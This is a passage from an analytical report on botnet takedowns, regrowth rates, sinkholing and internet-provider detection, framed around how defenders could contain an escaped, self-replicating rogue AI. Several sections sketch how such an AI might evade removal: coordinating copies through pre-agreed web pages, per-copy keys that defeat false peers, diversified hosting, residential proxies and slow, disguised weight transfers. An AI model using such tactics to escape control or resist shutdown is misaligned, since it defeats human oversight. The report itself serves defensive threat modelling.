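Signed commands therefore limit what defenders gain from a captured channel. Defenders can block the operator's commands and record which machines are infected, but they can't issue commands the machines will accept unless they steal or seize the keys. That is why the FBI's access to the Qakbot administrators' computers was so valuable.

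Signing commands soon became normal. In *SoK*, a 2013 study of botnets whose machines connect directly to each other, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues found that all those still active signed their commands. Storm, an older botnet, did not, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could make its machines run any program. A few botnets that did sign had a smaller flaw, in that their commands carried nothing to mark them as new, so an outsider could resend an old one. This is of little use to defenders unless the operator once sent a command that would help them if repeated.

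### Peer-to-peer links

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine keeps a list of other infected machines, its peers, and contacts them regularly. The operator gives a signed order to a few machines and it spreads from one to the next, so there is no central server to seize.

The weakness is in each machine's list of peers. A signature proves that an order is genuine, but not that the machine passing it on is infected. Rossow and colleagues argue that peers in such a network cannot properly authenticate each other, because that would require a central authority, which the design is meant to avoid. Defenders can therefore join the network, pose as peers and try to replace every genuine entry on every list with the address of a sinkhole. They must also block any backup channel, or the machines will use it to find their operator again.

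Rossow and colleagues tried this on a small scale against all four families of peer-to-peer botnet that were active in November 2012. They first measured how many machines there were. One method was to go from peer to peer asking for lists, and the other was to insert false peers and wait for machines to make contact. For the larger of two Sality networks, the first method found about 22,000 addresses in a day and the second about 912,000. Most infected machines were behind home routers or company firewalls, which let them call out but stopped strangers from calling in. (Addresses overstate the number of machines, since one machine may use several in a day.)

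They then built prototypes of the attacks and found large differences between the botnets.

| Botnet | How false peers displace real ones | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | One exchange can replace a machine's entire list | A backup domain name; frequent changes to the encryption and protocol |
| ZeroAccess | Entries with recent timestamps push out older ones | Real peers overwrite the false entries within seconds, so the flood must continue |
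| Zeus | Forged messages redirect existing entries to a sinkhole | Machines block addresses that contact them too often; generated domain names as a backup |
| Sality | A false peer must first build up a good reputation | Entries with good reputations are very hard to remove |

Rossow and colleagues found that every botnet they studied was vulnerable to at least one kind of attack, but they thought Zeus and Sality would be difficult to defeat. A Zeus machine that received no update for seven days looked for new peers at a set of fixed addresses and then at 1,000 generated domain names a week. An attack on the peer lists alone would therefore have worked only temporarily, and the researchers concluded that defenders would need to coordinate such an attack with several domain registries.

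In 2014, defenders took over the channels that carried commands to GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, which was stealing from bank accounts and installing ransomware. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes the operation of 30 May. The defenders spread a false peer list from machine to machine, redirected the malware's generated domain names to sinkholes under a court order, and took the operators' own servers offline so that the operators could not fight back during the first hours. CrowdStrike counted more than two million machines cut off. The operation took months to prepare, but the defenders had to hit all the channels at almost the same time.

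### Why Sality lasted until 2026

Sality appeared in 2003 and acquired its peer-to-peer network in 2008. Every 40 minutes, each infected machine checked whether the peers on its list were still online. A peer's reputation rose if it answered correctly and fell if it didn't. Machines recommended only peers with good reputations to each other. A sinkhole could earn a good reputation by following the protocol exactly, and some did in the 2013 study. But this did not remove the real peers from the machines' lists, because they had good reputations too.

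Rossow and colleagues found that a forged message could make a machine infected with Sality store the wrong contact details for a real peer, so that the peer seemed offline. This worked only on machines that outsiders could reach, and most infected machines were behind routers or firewalls. The researchers found nothing that worked on the rest and called Sality's design "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

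Defenders overcame this on 31 August 2026. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that they began with the "super peers", the publicly reachable machines that held the network together. They invalidated the real entries on the super peers' lists and inserted sinkholes in their place. The defenders could not reach the machines behind firewalls, but those machines still made their routine checks. When one contacted a sinkhole, the sinkhole made it empty its own list, which isolated it permanently. The operation cut off more than 15,000 machines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, American authorities also seized related domain names, and Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania took action against others. Infected machines might otherwise have downloaded more malware from those domains.

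All this relied on reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves without its source code. The researchers had to learn the format and encryption of the messages, how reputations rose and fell, and exactly when a machine would drop an entry. They then had to write software that followed these rules closely enough for infected machines to accept it. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who had worked on both the Conficker analysis and the 2013 study, called this the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever carried out (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

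The delay probably had other causes besides difficulty. Europol, the EU's police agency, dates the police work back only to 2017, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026). Sality was also not very lucrative. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's main tool of the past eight years, which diverted cryptocurrency payments, stole at least $150,000. A botnet that did more damage might have attracted the necessary effort much sooner. Sality had meanwhile shrunk from a peak that Europol put at up to one million machines, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), so the takedown reached only a small remnant, and the operator is still free.

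Sality's operator also had no good way to update the copies already in place, a handicap that a rogue AI need not share. Sality spread by attaching itself to other programs, so a new version would have competed with the old one for the same files. The operator did once release a version that fixed a serious flaw, but it formed a second, separate network. CrowdStrike notes that the protocol still behaved as it had 20 years earlier, so any weakness that researchers discovered was permanent and they could take as long as they needed.

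### WannaCry's accidental off switch

A security researcher stopped the spread of the WannaCry worm by accident in May 2017, though people sometimes cite the case as proof that a defender can stop a worm with one quick action. WannaCry was ransomware that spread around the world and locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher, saw the name in the code and registered it for about ten dollars so that he could track infections, as he often did with botnets. He learned only afterwards that this had stopped the worm from spreading further.

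Anyone could lawfully have registered the domain name, so in that sense Hutchins used legitimate access. But registering it worked only because WannaCry's creators had made the worm check for it, perhaps to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer every request. Defenders can't count on an opponent to leave such a check in place, and versions of WannaCry without it appeared within days.

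### Copies that need no orders

Taking over a command server would not have stopped WannaCry, because it spread and locked files without waiting for instructions. A rogue AI could be far more independent. Each complete copy of a capable model can choose its own next step, so a copy that has lost contact with the others could still look for money, hardware and places to hide. A bot that has lost its operator can only repeat what it was doing before, though even that can be harmful. CrowdStrike warns that malware Sality had already installed is still active.

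The strength of this argument depends on how the AI runs. A light agent stops working if it loses its connection to the hosted model. A large model may also need connections between servers. The uncompressed 500-billion-parameter model described earlier needs thirteen H100 chips, and a typical server holds eight, so at least two servers would have to exchange data constantly. Cutting the connection between them would stop the model. If the AI compressed its weights to half their size, though, the model would fit on one server and would no longer need that connection.

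The best argument for cutting off a complete copy of the AI that runs on its own machine is that isolated copies can't pool their money or chips, divide up a large task, warn each other that defenders have found a hiding place, or pass on what they have learned. A hundred isolated copies are much less dangerous than a hundred working together, and defenders can deal with them one by one.

This is a better argument for containment than for elimination, because copies of an AI need less coordination to survive than to carry out a large attack. Copies of the same model would also tend to make similar choices in similar circumstances, and they could agree in advance on what to do if they lost contact. Machines infected with Conficker used only the date to calculate where to look for messages. Copies of an AI could choose pages on ordinary websites in the same way, and nobody could block all of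 those pages beforehand. The companies that run the websites could still find and remove the messages, as Google could with Glassworm's calendar entries, but only if they could recognise them.

False peers would probably also be less effective against a rogue AI. Sality accepted any machine that answered correctly, but an AI could give each copy its own key and have the others reject any machine without a recognized key. Defenders would then have to capture a running copy and use its key to impersonate it. They might learn a lot before the other copies noticed, unless the AI had divided its copies into isolated groups.

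Speed may matter more than any of these details. Conficker's author responded to the defenders in less than three weeks, and an AI might redesign its channel in hours, making months of reverse engineering obsolete. Defenders could use AI to analyse the new design faster, but they would still need registries and hosting companies to act on the results. Constant change would also be risky for the AI, because every copy has to learn about the new channel through the old one, and any copy that is offline or already cut off at that moment may lose contact with the rest.

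## How quickly disrupted networks come back

A takedown that cuts off almost all of a botnet may gain defenders only a few weeks if the operator can rebuild it. Past recoveries have taken from an hour to most of a year, and a few networks never returned.

### Six takedowns and what followed

| Network | Takedown | Active again | What the takedown left |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, which stole banking details and opened the way for ransomware | October 2020 | Within weeks | The operators and a few servers |
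| Emotet, which installed other criminals' malware | January 2021 | November 2021 | Some of the operators, and TrickBot |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | December 2023 | The operators and their code |
| KV botnet, old routers that Chinese state hackers used to hide their attacks | December 2023 | Attempts within days; rebuilding by late 2024 | Routers that no longer got security updates |
| Lumma, a password stealer rented to criminals | May 2025 | June 2025 | The developers and their customers |
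| DanaBot, a banking and password stealer | May 2025 | November 2025 | Developers and code |

TrickBot's operators started replacing servers as soon as they lost them. Microsoft announced that by 18 October 2020 it and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified. The operators had tried to add 59 of those 128 after the takedown began. TrickBot survived and helped revive Emotet about ten months after Emotet's own takedown, when machines infected with TrickBot began installing it.

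The date when a disrupted network is first seen again is a poor measure of its size. Qakbot came back as a small email campaign with a new version of the program, and its operators did not regain the 700,000 machines the FBI had identified. Lumma, by contrast, was close to its earlier level of activity by July 2025.

### Kimwolf and its imitators

Kimwolf shows how quickly a botnet can regain its full size. It spread through residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through devices in other people's homes. A flaw in the largest service, IPIDEA, let Kimwolf's operators reach poorly protected TV boxes on the same home networks. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security firm Synthient, saw the botnet nearly double in a week in early December 2025. After a takedown aimed at its control servers, Brundage saw it grow from almost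 nothing to two million infected systems in a couple of days.

These figures are rough because home internet addresses change. XLab counted 2.7 million addresses over three days that month but at most 1.83 million on any one day. Even so, the recovery was very fast, probably because the takedown had not fixed the vulnerable devices or blocked the route to them.

Closing the route Kimwolf had been using helped more. Brundage warned 11 proxy companies on 17 December, and IPIDEA blocked that access. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that publishing the flaw had slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several new botnets had copied its method and were competing for the same devices.

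There is less evidence about what happened after the March 2026 seizures. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported in August on the version with a backup server on Tor, but could not establish whether the original operators had made it. According to Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7*, researchers found that version on 3 February, more than six weeks before the seizures were announced. The version therefore shows how quickly the developers adapted to the December 2025 takedowns, but it is poor evidence of regrowth after March. It also now relies on separate programs to find and infect devices, and those programs may keep running after defenders seize the command servers.

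DDoS attacks on Russian targets did not ease after the seizures, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). That could reflect a recovery by Kimwolf or the growth of rival botnets.

A botnet's code can also survive the loss of any one network. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, August 2026) described an exposed server that held the Moobot botnet's source code and records of active attacks, two years after a court-authorised operation against the botnet. Anyone with the code can start another botnet, much as anyone with an open-weight model can run another copy.

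### Networks that stayed down

Some botnets failed to return because their infected machines could not find a new server. When defenders attacked the spam botnet Grum in July 2012, its operators moved to six new servers in Ukraine, which went offline overnight. A researcher at FireEye told eWeek, in *Grum botnet shutdown sharply cuts spam levels but for how long*, that the takedown should last because Grum's machines could not adapt to new servers. The operators would have had to infect them all again.

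Rustock, another spam botnet, also stayed down, although nobody was arrested. US marshals had seized its servers from five hosting companies in seven cities in March 2011 (eWeek, *Botnet Takedowns*, 2011). A complete copy of a rogue AI would not share Rustock's reliance on servers for orders.

The Kelihos botnet appeared in late 2010, shortly after defenders dismantled its predecessor, Waledac, and lasted until 2017. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* says that its operator rebuilt it after each of several takedowns, making it sturdier every time. It ended when Spanish police arrested the operator and defenders took over the peer-to-peer network. Because these happened together, it's unclear which mattered more.

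### What partial takedowns miss

Individual cases depend heavily on which networks people chose to write about. Several research groups have tried to measure the effects more systematically.

In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues examined how much of a botnet's infrastructure defenders had overlooked. They took the domain names listed in the court papers and searched an archive of domain lookups for other names that had recently pointed to the same servers. They kept only the names that known malware used or that had a bad reputation. They also ran the malware in a laboratory, made its usual servers appear dead and recorded where it tried to connect next.

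The researchers judged each takedown by dividing the daily lookups for the names they had found by the daily lookups for the names defenders had targeted. A ratio well above one suggested that defenders had missed much of the network. For names used by known malware, the ratio was 0.91 for a 2011 operation against Kelihos and 0.98 for a 2012 operation against a Zeus botnet. It was 13.8 for Microsoft's 2012 action against malicious names under the domain 3322.org. Microsoft had taken over the name service for the whole domain, so the malicious names it failed to recognise kept working, on a more dependable service than before.

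Lookups only roughly indicate how many machines are infected, and a good ratio did not guarantee lasting success. New versions of Kelihos appeared soon after the operation, possibly because its malware had a peer-to-peer backup that the domain seizures did not affect.

Nadji and colleagues also tested 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. They concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. Of these, 25 had no backup and 17 had a fixed list of extra names. The other three botnets used generated names or peer-to-peer links. Most of the criminals had not prepared for a competent takedown. A capable AI would be much less likely to leave out a backup, so the historical record may overstate how well takedowns would work against one.

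### Back online in a day

The best measurements of recovery come from services that knock websites offline for a fee. These services advertise openly, so researchers can watch them return. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of domain seizures by American, British and Dutch police. The researchers monitored the services weekly, recorded visits to the seized domains and analysed four separate sets of attack data.

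On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest services, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back under new names, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, in a median of 42 hours. The nine repeat targets had learned to set up faster, and typically had a working site within an hour of buying a new domain name.

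Some operators had prepared well in advance. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) reports that, after an earlier round of seizures in December 2018, one service was back among the world's million most visited sites three days later. Its operator had registered the new domain six months earlier and left it unused, and customers could still log in with their old passwords.

Vu and colleagues found that the returning services attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. The first wave also coincided with a clear fall in weekly attacks, from about 45,000 to 25,000 on one set of sensors and from about 80,000 to 40,000 on another. But the volume recovered within about six weeks, and the second wave had no clear effect. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the police may not have caused all of the first drop.

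Spam often returns to its earlier level within about six weeks of a takedown. Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, modelled how takedowns affected the amount of spam that internet providers hosted. According to a summary by Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *Marked for Disruption*, they found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, though those in which police seized equipment tended to work best over the long term.

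These studies measure total crime, which recovers partly because new criminals replace the ones who lose their servers. Vu and colleagues found that small new services accounted for much of the rebound. A single rogue AI would have no competitors ready to take its place, unless other AIs had escaped too. The six-week figure is therefore a poor estimate of how quickly one AI would recover.

Ife and colleagues came closer to following individual networks by tracking three malware operations that defenders attacked in late 2015. They used a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, sampled one day a week. Downloads of Dridex increased while defenders were redirecting its traffic to sinkholes, perhaps because its operators were making up for expected losses. Dorkbot's network activity fell sharply but soon recovered. Upatre declined steeply after Russian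 police arrested members of a group that used it. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the disruption method from differences between the groups.

### An illustration of repeated takedowns

A simple model illustrates why the speed of regrowth matters so much. Its numbers are not estimates for any real AI.

Suppose a network doubles in size every *d* days and defenders hit it every *T* days, each time removing a fraction *f*. The surviving fraction, 1 − *f*, grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) before the next hit. The network shrinks over time only if (1 − *f*) × 2^(*T*/*d*) is less than one, so each hit must remove a fraction greater than 1 − 2^(−*T*/*d*).

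| Time between hits | Doubling time | Share each hit must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 60 days | 50% |
| 60 days | 7 days | 99.7% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 50% |
| 1 day | 7 days | 9.4% |

In early December 2025, Kimwolf was doubling in size about every seven days. Against a network growing that fast, a mediocre operation every few days might succeed where an excellent one every two months would fail. Some companies already work this way. CyberScoop reported that Lumen had blocked more than 550 servers linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf since October 2025. But blocking a server doesn't clean the machines that used it, so those blocks don't count as removals in the model.

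The model's most serious omission is the limited supply of usable machines. A network can't keep doubling once it has infected most of the devices it can reach. Suppose there are two million such devices and growth follows a standard logistic curve, slowing as the supply runs out. If the network initially doubled every seven days and a hit removed 90 percent of it every 60 days, it would recover to about 98 percent of its maximum before each hit but spend about three weeks of each cycle below half its maximum. Defenders could cap its size permanently by reducing the supply, as IPIDEA did when it closed the route into home networks.

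The supply of vulnerable devices can also grow. In CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*, Zach Edwards of the security company Infoblox blamed the spread of botnets on people buying more insecure gadgets. A rogue AI that had to run its own large model would have far fewer machines to use, because a device like a TV box has nowhere near enough memory. A small agent that relied on a model hosted elsewhere could spread to almost any server.

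The model also treats every hit as equally effective, although both sides learn. An operator who loses a server may redesign the network, as Kimwolf's operator did within two months, while defenders who have already analysed one version may need less time for the next. Because the model always leaves a fraction of the network running, it can't represent the elimination of a rogue AI, which would require finding every copy.

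### The last survivor

Suppose an AI has copies in 50 hiding places and defenders have a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, defenders have about an 8 percent chance (0.95^50) of finding all 50, and on average they miss two or three. To have a 95 percent chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one.

A second search with the same success rate would reduce the chance of a survivor to about 12 percent, if nothing regrew in the meantime. The real chance is probably higher, because the places defenders missed the first time are likely to be the hardest to find.

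How much a surviving copy matters depends on how fast it replicates. If the number of copies doubled every week, one survivor would grow back to 50 copies in about 40 days. If the number doubled every 60 days, the same recovery would take about 11 months, giving defenders much longer to search.

In practice, hiding places are seldom independent of one another. Unit 42 noticed that several Kimwolf servers had the same SSH host key, a code that identifies a server to people logging in remotely. The researchers searched for that key and found 22 servers in one Russian network. Someone had probably copied one setup from machine to machine.

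If the AI's 50 hiding places fell into five groups of ten, and finding one exposed its whole group, the chance that any copy survived would fall from 92 to 23 percent. If all 50 shared one weakness, the chance would be 5 percent. The average number of surviving copies is the same in all three cases, because defenders who miss a shared weakness miss every copy that has it. But defenders trying to eliminate the AI should still prefer shared weaknesses, since a single surviving copy can undo their work.

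Copies of one model might well share weaknesses, since they tend to make similar choices. An AI that understood this could vary its hosting companies, software and payment methods. But this takes effort, and each new arrangement is another chance to make a mistake.

### Arrests and the fear of prison

Human operators can go to prison. An arrest removes someone who knows how to rebuild the network, and it may frighten others into giving up.

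Removing the operator works best when the network depends on one person or a small group, as Kelihos did. It works less well when the tools are widely available. Virus Bulletin's *Are takedowns an exercise in futility?* (2010) reported that different attackers were using the Mariposa botnet's malware within days of the announcement of its operators' arrest. Each surviving copy of a rogue AI would have the same skills as the copies defenders had deleted, so the remaining copies would not lose any expertise.

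Fear of arrest seems to have contributed to the results Vu and colleagues measured. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain during the first wave, and 23 of the 48 seized services never returned. One operator called the income risky and unsustainable, and others offered their source code for sale or looked for freelance work. Users of a large hacking forum were more likely to expect arrest than they had been five years earlier. The operators who quit were probably the least committed, which would help explain why every service seized in the second wave came back.

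British police had also set up fake attack services that warned anyone who registered, so that customers would distrust the real ones. None of this has a clear counterpart for an AI. An AI might change its behavior to avoid deletion, but it could not quit and take a lawful job, and hiding better might serve it just as well as stopping. Vu and colleagues note that cybercriminals sometimes get bored, but defenders could not rely on an AI doing the same. Past recovery times reflect these human reasons for delay, so an AI with the same resources might rebuild faster.

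Deterrence could still work on people who help a rogue AI, for example by renting it servers or moving its money. Police have influenced minor participants in cybercrime cheaply. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that paid attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended.

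## What internet access providers can see and cut off

A takedown leaves infected machines in place, and outsiders who find an infected machine usually know only its IP address. The access provider that assigned the address knows which customer was using it and how to contact them. The provider also carries the customer's traffic, so it can filter or cut off that traffic.

### What encryption leaves visible

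Most internet traffic is encrypted, which stops a provider from reading it. But the provider has to know where to deliver the data, so it can see the address at each end of a connection, as well as how much data passes and when. It can often also see which domain names a customer looks up, unless the customer encrypts those lookups and sends them to another company. It usually can't tell which device in a home is using a connection, because all the devices share one public address.

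The addresses, volumes and timing of traffic are enough to reveal some botnets. Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites* describes how the network carrier's researchers search its traffic for odd patterns, such as many Asus routers contacting the same server. They often detect a botnet as soon as its command server comes online.

Other malware is easy to notice because of how it spreads. Mirai, a family of malware that infects cameras, video recorders and routers, scans the internet for victims and so contacts many addresses that nobody uses. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, monitored about 300,000 such addresses. They recognised Mirai because each of its probes contained a number that is normally random but always matched the address being contacted. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, noted that providers could also trace the Aisuru botnet's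 attacks to infected customers, because the botnet could not fake its source addresses.

A rogue AI might give a provider none of these clues if its copies used different servers, scanned for no victims and attacked nobody.

### Notices, quarantine and filters

Çetin and colleagues tested what happens when a provider tells customers about an infection. They worked with a European provider that had several million customers and received daily reports of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation. Between November 2017 and April 2018 they randomly assigned customers infected with Mirai to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days.

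Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved domains, including webmail, online banks and sites with cleanup tools. If they tried to browse elsewhere, they got a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. They could release themselves by describing on a form the steps they had taken, though they lost this option after repeated quarantines. The provider released everyone after 30 days.

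| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, with an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The researchers counted customers as clean only if no sign of Mirai reappeared in the following three weeks. Quarantine clearly helped, but the groups were too small to measure its benefit precisely. Email had no measurable effect. Most devices recovered even when the customer received no notice, probably because Mirai usually disappears when a device restarts. A rogue AI that saved itself to disk would survive a restart, so the 92 percent figure is weak evidence of how often quarantine would remove one.

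Quarantine got people to act, even when they misunderstood the problem. About a third of quarantined customers said they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40 percent said they had disconnected a device, which would cut off a rogue AI as well as Mirai. Only 5 of 97 customers quarantined in an earlier stage of the study showed signs of Mirai again in the next five months. The researchers could not explain why so few did, given that most of the vulnerable devices in their laboratory were reinfected within an hour.

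The provider's biggest limitation was not knowing about most of the infections. The researchers' sensors detected about 150 infected addresses a day on its network, while Shadowserver's reports covered only about a tenth as many. The provider also never quarantined business customers, who might own the kind of server a rogue AI would want, and infections on its business network lasted a median of 198 hours.

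Providers can filter traffic without customers doing anything. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) describes a network operator that stopped about a terabit of outgoing malicious traffic by setting up about 200 rules to block traffic to botnet command servers. The devices remained infected but stopped receiving orders. Nokia sells such filters.

Attackers can sometimes get around a filter. Some providers blocked the port, or numbered channel, that infected machines used to send spam directly. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) reports that the machines then switched to the providers' own mail servers, and that in various cases spam returned to its old volume within about a month. A complete copy of a rogue AI needs no orders, so a filter would have to block whatever else the copy used the network for.

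### Conficker six years on

The Conficker worm provides the best evidence of how long a cleanup takes when it isn't urgent. Its creators abandoned it after defenders blocked its domain names, but the infected machines kept contacting the defenders' sinkholes. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare cleanup in 62 countries.

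After Conficker infections peaked, the number in the median country fell by about 0.9 percent a week, or about 37 percent a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52)). Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected at the end of the study. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests that its victims replaced their computers less often than other people did.

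Some countries set up national centres to collect data on infections, alert providers and help customers clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. They examined only a handful of them, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had sent Conficker data to providers. The researchers suspect that some providers ignored the data because the worm no longer seemed dangerous.

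That was probably a mistake, because a machine with one old infection is often open to others. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap was 6 percent when the researchers compared the lists day by day, which reduces errors caused by machines changing addresses.

Dormant copies of a rogue AI could benefit if providers lost interest once the AI seemed contained. Through automatic updates, software companies might reach more of the remaining machines than providers could. Asghari and colleagues found that software piracy and a country's level of digital development together explained 78 percent of the variation in how badly Conficker hit each country, after allowing for its share of vulnerable computers. People with pirated software often turn off automatic updates, which the researchers concluded are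 among the strongest tools available.

### Where the infected machines are

Defenders could reach most infected homes without the cooperation of every internet provider. Van Eeten and colleagues analysed 138 million IP addresses that contacted a spam trap (a domain set up only to receive junk mail) between 2005 and 2008. Ten providers accounted for about 30 percent of the addresses, and 50 accounted for more than half.

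Providers also differ in how well they keep their networks free of infected machines. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010), which summarizes related work by van Eeten's team, reports tenfold differences in infections between providers working under similar conditions. Large providers had fewer infected machines per customer than small ones. Performance changed little from year to year, so defenders could know in advance which providers would need the most help.

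Contacting enough customers is harder. One provider with more than four million customers told van Eeten's team that it contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1 percent had infected machines, it would have needed 40 months to contact them all, even with no new infections.

Many kinds of rogue AI are also unlikely to be found on home connections, because few homes could run a large model. By contrast, Çetin and colleagues found about 87 percent of Mirai's addresses on home broadband networks and only 0.2 percent at hosting companies. Access providers would therefore be more useful against light agents and against hijacked home devices that relay an AI's traffic.

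### How carriers cut off McColo

Access providers and hosting companies rely on larger carriers to connect them to the rest of the internet, and a carrier can refuse their traffic. McColo, a Californian hosting company, housed the command servers of six major botnets. Clayton (2009) reports in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that complaints about the company had been ineffective. Its two carriers disconnected it on 11 November 2008, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

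Spam dropped immediately. Clayton confirmed the drop using the records of a British provider with about 150,000 customers, and cited reports that spam had fallen to as little as a third of its previous level. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* (2008) put the decline in attempted deliveries at about 60 percent. Other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources for mail servers to block, suggested that the low estimates came from people who counted only the messages that got past such lists.

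Four days later, McColo found a reseller that connected it to another carrier, Telia. Telia cut the connection within hours, but the botnets' operators had already used it. The security firm FireEye believed that thousands of machines in the Rustock botnet had probably switched to a new command server in Russia, according to eWeek's *McColo shutdown strands tons of zombies*. Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level (Martin, 2009, *Spam levels recover*).

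The carriers could have tried to block only the botnet traffic, but a contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, explained why they might not want to. The carriers would have needed to know which ports the botnets used, and some infected machines could switch ports. The contributor also thought that a carrier could defend a complete disconnection more easily than selective, secret filtering.

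McColo was an unusually easy target because so much of its business was criminal, but Spamhaus and others had still warned about it for several years before carriers disconnected it. A rogue AI might rent servers from a large, reputable cloud company whose other customers include hospitals and banks. Disconnecting that company would be a much more drastic step than disconnecting McColo because it would cut off those customers too, and no carrier would do it lightly.

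### Traffic that looks like a household's

Website operators often distrust visitors who connect from data centres, where bots usually run. Residential proxy services, like those Kimwolf exploited, avoid this suspicion by relaying requests through home devices, so the website receives the home device's address. Blocking that address may also block a real customer.

Some proxy companies get these devices through apps. SecurityWeek reported that the operators of IPIDEA, the largest of these services, paid app developers to include its software, usually per download. The app turned the user's device into a relay, typically without their knowledge. Some cheap TV boxes come with proxy software already installed.

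In January 2026 Google used legal action to seize domains that controlled the devices in the IPIDEA proxy network, and added automatic protection for Android users, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026) reports that Google had seen more than 550 groups of attackers using IPIDEA's addresses in a single week that month.

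IPIDEA was back at nearly half strength within hours, according to CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*. Lumen found that for several months IPIDEA had about a quarter fewer devices than before. By early July it had passed its old size and was using close to ten million addresses a day.

IPIDEA recovered partly by working with its competitors. Lumen found that at least four other large proxy services had links to IPIDEA that the disruption had not affected. In July Google and its partners acted against NetNut, one of those services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) says that proxy companies buy capacity from each other when they lose devices, so a lasting disruption would have to target several of them together.

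A rogue AI could pay for a residential proxy service, which routes traffic through devices in people's homes, to make a rented server look like an ordinary household when it opened accounts on websites. This would give it an address but no computing power. The proxy would hide the AI from the websites, but the household's access provider could still see a device exchanging data with the proxy company's servers. Lumen has urged telecom companies to block the servers that control malicious proxy networks and to find out how many of their customers' devices contact them.

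Finding a home device that relays an AI's traffic probably wouldn't reveal the AI itself. To find out who had used the relay, investigators would need the proxy company's records, or a carrier that could match the timing and size of traffic entering and leaving the home. Some people let proxy companies use their connections for money, so a provider can't assume that every relay device is infected.

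### Moving 500 gigabytes of weights

Compressed to half their size, the weights of the 500-billion-parameter model described earlier would take up about 500 gigabytes, or four trillion bits.

| Connection | Upload speed | Time to send 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary home broadband | 20 Mbit/s | About 56 hours |
| Gigabit home broadband | 1 Gbit/s | About 67 minutes |
| Data-centre link | 10 Gbit/s | Under 7 minutes |

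These times assume the connection runs at full speed throughout. It is unusual for an ordinary household to upload at full speed for more than two days, and its provider could easily notice. Splitting the file among several destinations wouldn't shorten the transfer, because every piece has to leave through the same connection. The AI could make the transfer less obvious by using a tenth of the speed, but the transfer would then take 23 days.

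Even a conspicuous upload doesn't prove that a rogue AI sent it, since people also send large amounts of data when they back up photographs or videos. Suppose one in a thousand of a provider's four million customers uploads 500 gigabytes in a month. The provider would have 4,000 households to check, perhaps with no rogue AI among them. It could narrow the list by looking at where the data went, but many backup services rent space from the same cloud companies that an AI might use.

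Faster home connections will make the transfer harder to spot. Nokia says that providers are competing to offer gigabit uploads to homes. In a data centre, a seven-minute transfer of this size could easily look like routine copying. A rogue AI that used an open-weight model might never upload the weights, because each new machine could download its own copy.

Text instructions sent between running copies are far smaller than the weights. A 2,000-word message takes up about 12 kilobytes, one 40-millionth the size of the weights, and a 20 Mbit/s connection can send it in about five milliseconds. If the copies encrypted their messages and exchanged them through a popular website, a provider would see only a little ordinary web traffic. It would be more likely to notice many copies contacting the same obscure server.

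### Who pays, and what the law permits

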